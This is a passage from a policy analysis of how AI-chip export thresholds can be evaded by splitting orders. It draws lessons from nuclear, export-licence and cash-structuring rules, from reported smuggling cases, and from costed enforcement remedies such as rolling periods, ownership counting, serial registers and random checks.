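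Both governments would still have to include the amount and type of material in their accounting reports. If they reported honestly, the IAEA would know that 4 kilograms of plutonium had moved, but its inspectors might have had no chance to check the contents before they left.

A yearly counting period with the same threshold would cut the amount that could go unannounced in a year from four effective kilograms to one. It would also require notice for a larger share of ordinary trade, such as sales to a customer who takes 300 grams of plutonium every quarter.

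### A ban on splitting export orders

Under the US exception for shipments of limited value, companies can send certain controlled goods to most countries without a licence if the order is worth no more than the dollar limit on the control list. The rule published by BIS forbids exporters from presenting a larger order as two or more orders, or spreading it over several shipments, to make it seem to qualify. It also forbids the exporter and the customer from agreeing to "structure or adjust" orders to fit the limit.

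The rule also caps what one consignee may receive in a calendar year at 12 times the limit for each category of goods, even if the shipments go through several intermediaries. Tucker Arensberg, an American law firm, uses the example of a $5,000 limit. A customer who needed $5,000 of goods every month could receive all twelve orders, worth $60,000 in total, but an exporter could not split a single $15,000 order into three.

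The cap is easier to enforce than the ban on splitting orders, because an official only has to add up invoices and doesn't have to prove that smaller orders belonged together. The ban is still useful because it applies well below the cap. It also makes using two years' allowances around New Year risky, since 24 orders of $5,000 in a few weeks would be hard to explain as separate purchases.

A seller can also evade a dollar threshold by understating the price. The rule therefore uses the selling price or the normal American market price, whichever is higher. Thresholds measured in chips or TPP do not need this protection.

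An exporter may send an order that is below the limit in several shipments, for example when only half the goods are in stock. This would matter for AI chips too, since data centres often receive large orders in stages.

The rule dates from 1996, and CustomsMobile still listed it among the export regulations in March 2026. That suggests officials find it workable, but it is weak evidence that the rule prevents splitting, because a successfully split order looks like several ordinary sales in the exporter's records.

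### The offence of structuring cash transactions

US law on reporting cash is closer to a transfer notification than to a licence rule. The reporting threshold is $10,000, according to *31 U.S. Code § 5324*, a guide by the law firm Federal Criminal Defense Advocates. Splitting a large deposit into smaller ones to avoid the report is common enough to have a nickname, "smurfing".

The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* makes it a crime to split up a cash transaction to avoid a report. The offence covers transactions with "one or more" banks, so it applies even if no single bank handles enough cash to notice. It also covers attempts, people who help, and cash that someone splits up to carry across the border. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the person is also breaking another law or the splitting is part of a pattern of illegal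 activity worth more than $100,000 in 12 months.

People can face charges for splitting payments even when the money is legal. *Title 31 U.S. Code 5324*, by The Federal Criminal Attorneys, gives the example of a man who owes a friend $12,000 for remodelling work. The friend wants to hide the income from the tax authorities and asks for three cash payments of $4,000 over three days. Both men could face charges, even though one only agreed to pay that way. A similar law for chips could punish a buyer who split an order to avoid notification, even if the buyer could legally own the chips.

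It is hard to tell how well the offence deters people. As of July, TRAC, which compiles US federal enforcement records, had listed four convictions under the statute in its partial data for fiscal year 2026. The number may be low because few people structure transactions, because intent is hard to prove, or because prosecutors prefer other charges.

A neighbouring section of the same law lets the Treasury order businesses in a particular area to report transactions above whatever amount it chooses. The Treasury must have reasonable grounds to think that the extra records are needed to prevent evasion. An export agency with a similar power could lower its notice threshold for one country for a few months, instead of burdening exporters everywhere.

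### What the AI-chip smuggling cases show

American prosecutors have described several large schemes to send AI chips to China without a licence. Some defendants have pleaded guilty, but many of the allegations remain unproven.

In the largest case, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers from one American manufacturer in 2024 and 2025, according to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. They describe false records naming the company as the final user, unmarked boxes, and thousands of non-working replicas that replaced the real servers during inspections. By December 2026, one defendant had signed a plea agreement, another had pleaded not guilty and a third was still at large, according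 to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026).

This scheme relied on one large buyer. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the purchases at about 80,000 chips, equivalent to 141,000 H100s. Under a limit of 1,700 H100-equivalents per buyer per year, the same purchases would have required at least 42 buyers in each of the two years. A quantity threshold would have made the scheme much harder to organise, even if it could not have stopped it.

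Another group allegedly placed a single order for 750 servers, worth about $170 million, in the name of a Thai company. The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* says that 600 of the servers contained chips that needed a licence for China. The server company became suspicious, the chip maker could not confirm the final user, and the sale fell through. Six months after the first order, the group allegedly tried to buy 500 servers at once in the name of a second Thai company, and failed again.

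The closest case to a split shipment is one in Houston, where a businessman and his company pleaded guilty after exporting or trying to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. One of their orders was for 2,400 chips on 300 circuit boards. The Wire China, citing court documents, reports that the buyer and the seller, Lenovo, agreed to divide it into three transactions, starting with 32 boards. The Wire China does not link the division to any threshold. Lenovo knew the size of the whole order, so dividing it did not hide the total from the company, and there is no indication that Lenovo took part in the smuggling.

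That case involved a different kind of concealment. The businessman misled Lenovo about who the end users were, and prosecutors allege that others in the network bought chips through intermediaries, put an invented brand name on them and declared them as ordinary computer parts.

A case in Tampa, Florida, concerns smaller shipments. The Justice Department alleges that the buyer was a company with "Realtor" in its name that never took part in a property deal. According to Fortune (2025), the company allegedly sent 400 A100s to China in two shipments, and law enforcement disrupted two more. The average of 200 A100s per shipment equals about 63 H100s, which would have been below the Diffusion Rule's notice level of 200 H100s without any splitting.

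Other cases concern the route. In October 2026 prosecutors charged a Californian with smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China using false paperwork and shipments through third countries, according to the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026). EconoTimes describes a Los Angeles case in which the paperwork listed the destination as Malaysia or Singapore, where chips could be sent without a licence at the time.

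None of these accounts describes an order that someone divided to stay below a quantity threshold. Smugglers mainly used false buyers, documents and labels. But these cases are weak evidence of what smugglers would do under a threshold, because US rules required a licence to send even one of these chips to China, and dividing an order therefore brought no legal advantage. The Diffusion Rule did have a quantity allowance, but the government never enforced the rule. Nvidia's redesigned chips and the practice of smurfing suggest that people will adapt to a threshold when they can gain from doing so.

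### Large buyers and small lots

*AI chip smuggling into China*, a 2023 paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), outlines two ways that large-scale smuggling might develop. Many shell companies could buy small quantities from distributors, or a few companies posing as cloud providers could buy large quantities directly. Quantity thresholds would work much better against the second pattern, because a large buyer would have to report its purchases, lie about them or find many partners.

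The known cases mostly fit the second pattern. Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions totals about 157,000 chips. Roughly 130,000 of them went to two buyers, the Southeast Asian company in the $2.5 billion case and Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under US investigation. Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI considers it possible that none of the missing chips went to China.

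Large schemes are also easier to notice, so the list probably understates the role of small buyers. Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter of diverted computing power comes to light, but considers anything from 10 to 80 per cent plausible. It estimates that China had received smuggled chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The upper figure is more than five times the total from known allegations. In 2023 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) had made a much lower forecast, that smugglers could obtain thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year.

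Sales inside China are often small. Epoch AI cites one seller whose customers ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another who described an order for 2,000. A shipment of 300 H100s would be well under a limit of 1,700. However, a dealer in China can split a large shipment after it arrives, so these figures do not show how many chips crossed the border together.

One broker's order crossed a private size threshold. CNAS (2025) describes the order, which was for servers with 2,400 H100s and worth $120 million. According to Epoch AI, what appears to be the same order was so large that Nvidia had to inspect the installation in person.

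### Remedies and what they cost

Regulators can make it harder to split shipments by changing how they count or by looking for evidence that does not depend on the count. The table shows who has to carry out each remedy and which kinds of splitting it can expose.

| Remedy | Division it can expose | Who does the extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling counting period | By time | Exporters |
| Counting by ultimate owner | By recipient | Exporters and their customers |
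| Matching sender and receiver reports | By supplier and sometimes by route | Both governments |
| Serial-number register | All four, if owners record every resale | Manufacturers, owners and inspectors |
| Random checks below the threshold | Any of the four, by chance | Inspectors |
| Reports of suspicious patterns | By time and recipient | Sellers and the officials who read the reports |

A rolling period is the easiest of these to adopt. Exporters already have the date of each sale, and software can add up the previous twelve months. Officials can no longer restart every total on 1 January, but that is a minor inconvenience compared with the benefit of stopping exporters from using two years' allowances around New Year.

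#### Counting by ultimate owner

Ownership takes more effort to establish. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, analysed the ownership structure behind a chip importer with $4.6 billion of purchases. An exporter could not do this much research on every customer, and would usually have to rely on the customer's own account of who owns it.

A company's location is not a reliable substitute. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation that found some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia. A rule that exempted every buyer with an American address would not cover them. The November 2026 rule on remote access avoids this problem by taking parent companies into account. According to Morrison Foerster, it also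 applies to US chips that have been built into foreign-made servers.

Even perfect ownership records would not have exposed the Tampa company, because two of the defendants owned it. A regulator could also add together purchases by buyers who share a source of payment or a data centre. In the Houston case, more than $50 million of the funding came from China, which would have linked the purchases to a foreign customer. But exporters rarely see where a customer's money comes from, so banks or investigators would have to make the connection. The US provision on linked data centres and MIRI's proposed ban on breaking up clusters instead depend on where the chips end up.

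#### Matching sender and receiver reports

Trade statistics show roughly what matching can reveal. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The comparison works because only the exporter has a strong reason to hide the trade. Selling these chips is not illegal inside China, so importers there can declare them openly.

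Some of the gap may have an innocent explanation. Importing countries often record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they believe the goods are going. A server that a Malaysian factory sells to a dealer in Hong Kong could therefore appear in China's figures for imports from Malaysia but not in Malaysia's figures for exports to China. The statistics also cover servers in general and do not name the buyers. Investigators can use them to choose which route to examine, but not to identify individual shipments.

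Small consignments would still appear in such records if the reporting threshold were low enough. US exporters can skip the usual electronic declaration for some goods worth $2,500 or less, but they must add together the values of all items with the same commodity code, according to the eCFR. A single H100 costs far more than $2,500, so splitting an order into single chips would not avoid the declaration.

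Getting the receiving country to keep records is harder. In March 2025 Malaysia's trade minister said the United States had asked his government to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country (Fortune, 2025). In December 2026 Malaysia still lacked proper records of the companies importing the chips.

#### Serial-number registers

In a registry that lists each chip, splitting an order doesn't change the number of entries. Ten thousand chips need 10,000 entries whether one company buys them or six do. IAPS recommended a chip registry in 2023.

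A register is reliable only if each serial number belongs to the machine that carries it. In written testimony to the House science committee, Allen cited a news investigation that found smugglers had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other servers before an inspection. EconoTimes reports that in the $2.5 billion case, the manufacturer's compliance team counted 2,107 servers in August 2025, and prosecutors allege that the team was looking at replicas. Inspectors therefore need to check that a machine works and that the serial number stored in its electronics matches the expected one. This takes longer than reading labels and may require the owner to interrupt the machine's use.

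Rules that add split shipments together also need to count everything. A Taiwanese indictment of August 2026 alleges that 74 of 130 servers with B300 chips entered China. Without a record of how many servers there should have been, an inspector who visited the buyer and found the other 56 running normally might have seen nothing wrong.

#### Random checks below the threshold

Splitting an order among more buyers also creates more places for an inspector to look. If officials check each small buyer with probability p, and choose them independently, the chance that they visit at least one of k buyers is

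1 − (1 − p)^k

If inspectors had a 10 per cent chance of visiting each buyer, they would visit at least one of three buyers 27 per cent of the time, and at least one of six 47 per cent of the time. If the regulator halved the threshold, so that the six-buyer order needed twelve buyers, the figure would be 72 per cent. A lower threshold therefore makes random checks more likely to reach a buyer in a split order.

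These figures hold only if a visit always uncovers the scheme. If inspectors recognise a false buyer only half the time, the chance of catching a group of six falls from 47 to 26 per cent. The visits also have a cost, since checking a tenth of 5,000 small buyers would mean 500 visits a year, many of them abroad. Under the 1998 computer rule, US officials completed only 104 of 390 checks in a year, although the law required all of them.

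#### Reports of suspicious patterns

Sellers sometimes notice warning signs that a threshold misses. In the Thai case, the server company found it "odd" that nobody from the supposed buyer was on an email about the compliance review. In Houston, investigators went to a warehouse after receiving information about chips bound for China. Officials would hear of more such suspicions if sellers had a legal duty to report them, for example when orders stay just below a threshold month after month or when several new companies share an address.

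The duty would produce false alarms, because many small, regular orders are innocent and sellers who fear a penalty will report them anyway. Officials would need enough staff to sort through the reports, or they would miss the useful ones.

It would also fail where the seller's own employees were involved. One defendant in the $2.5 billion case was a co-founder and senior executive of the manufacturer, and prosecutors allege that he and others deceived its compliance team. The duty should therefore extend to chip makers, freight companies and data centres, whose staff may have no stake in the sale. Rewards could also help. Erich Grunewald of IAPS told The Wire China that the person who reported the Houston scheme acted out of goodwill, and pointed to a bill in Congress that would give people a stronger incentive to come forward.
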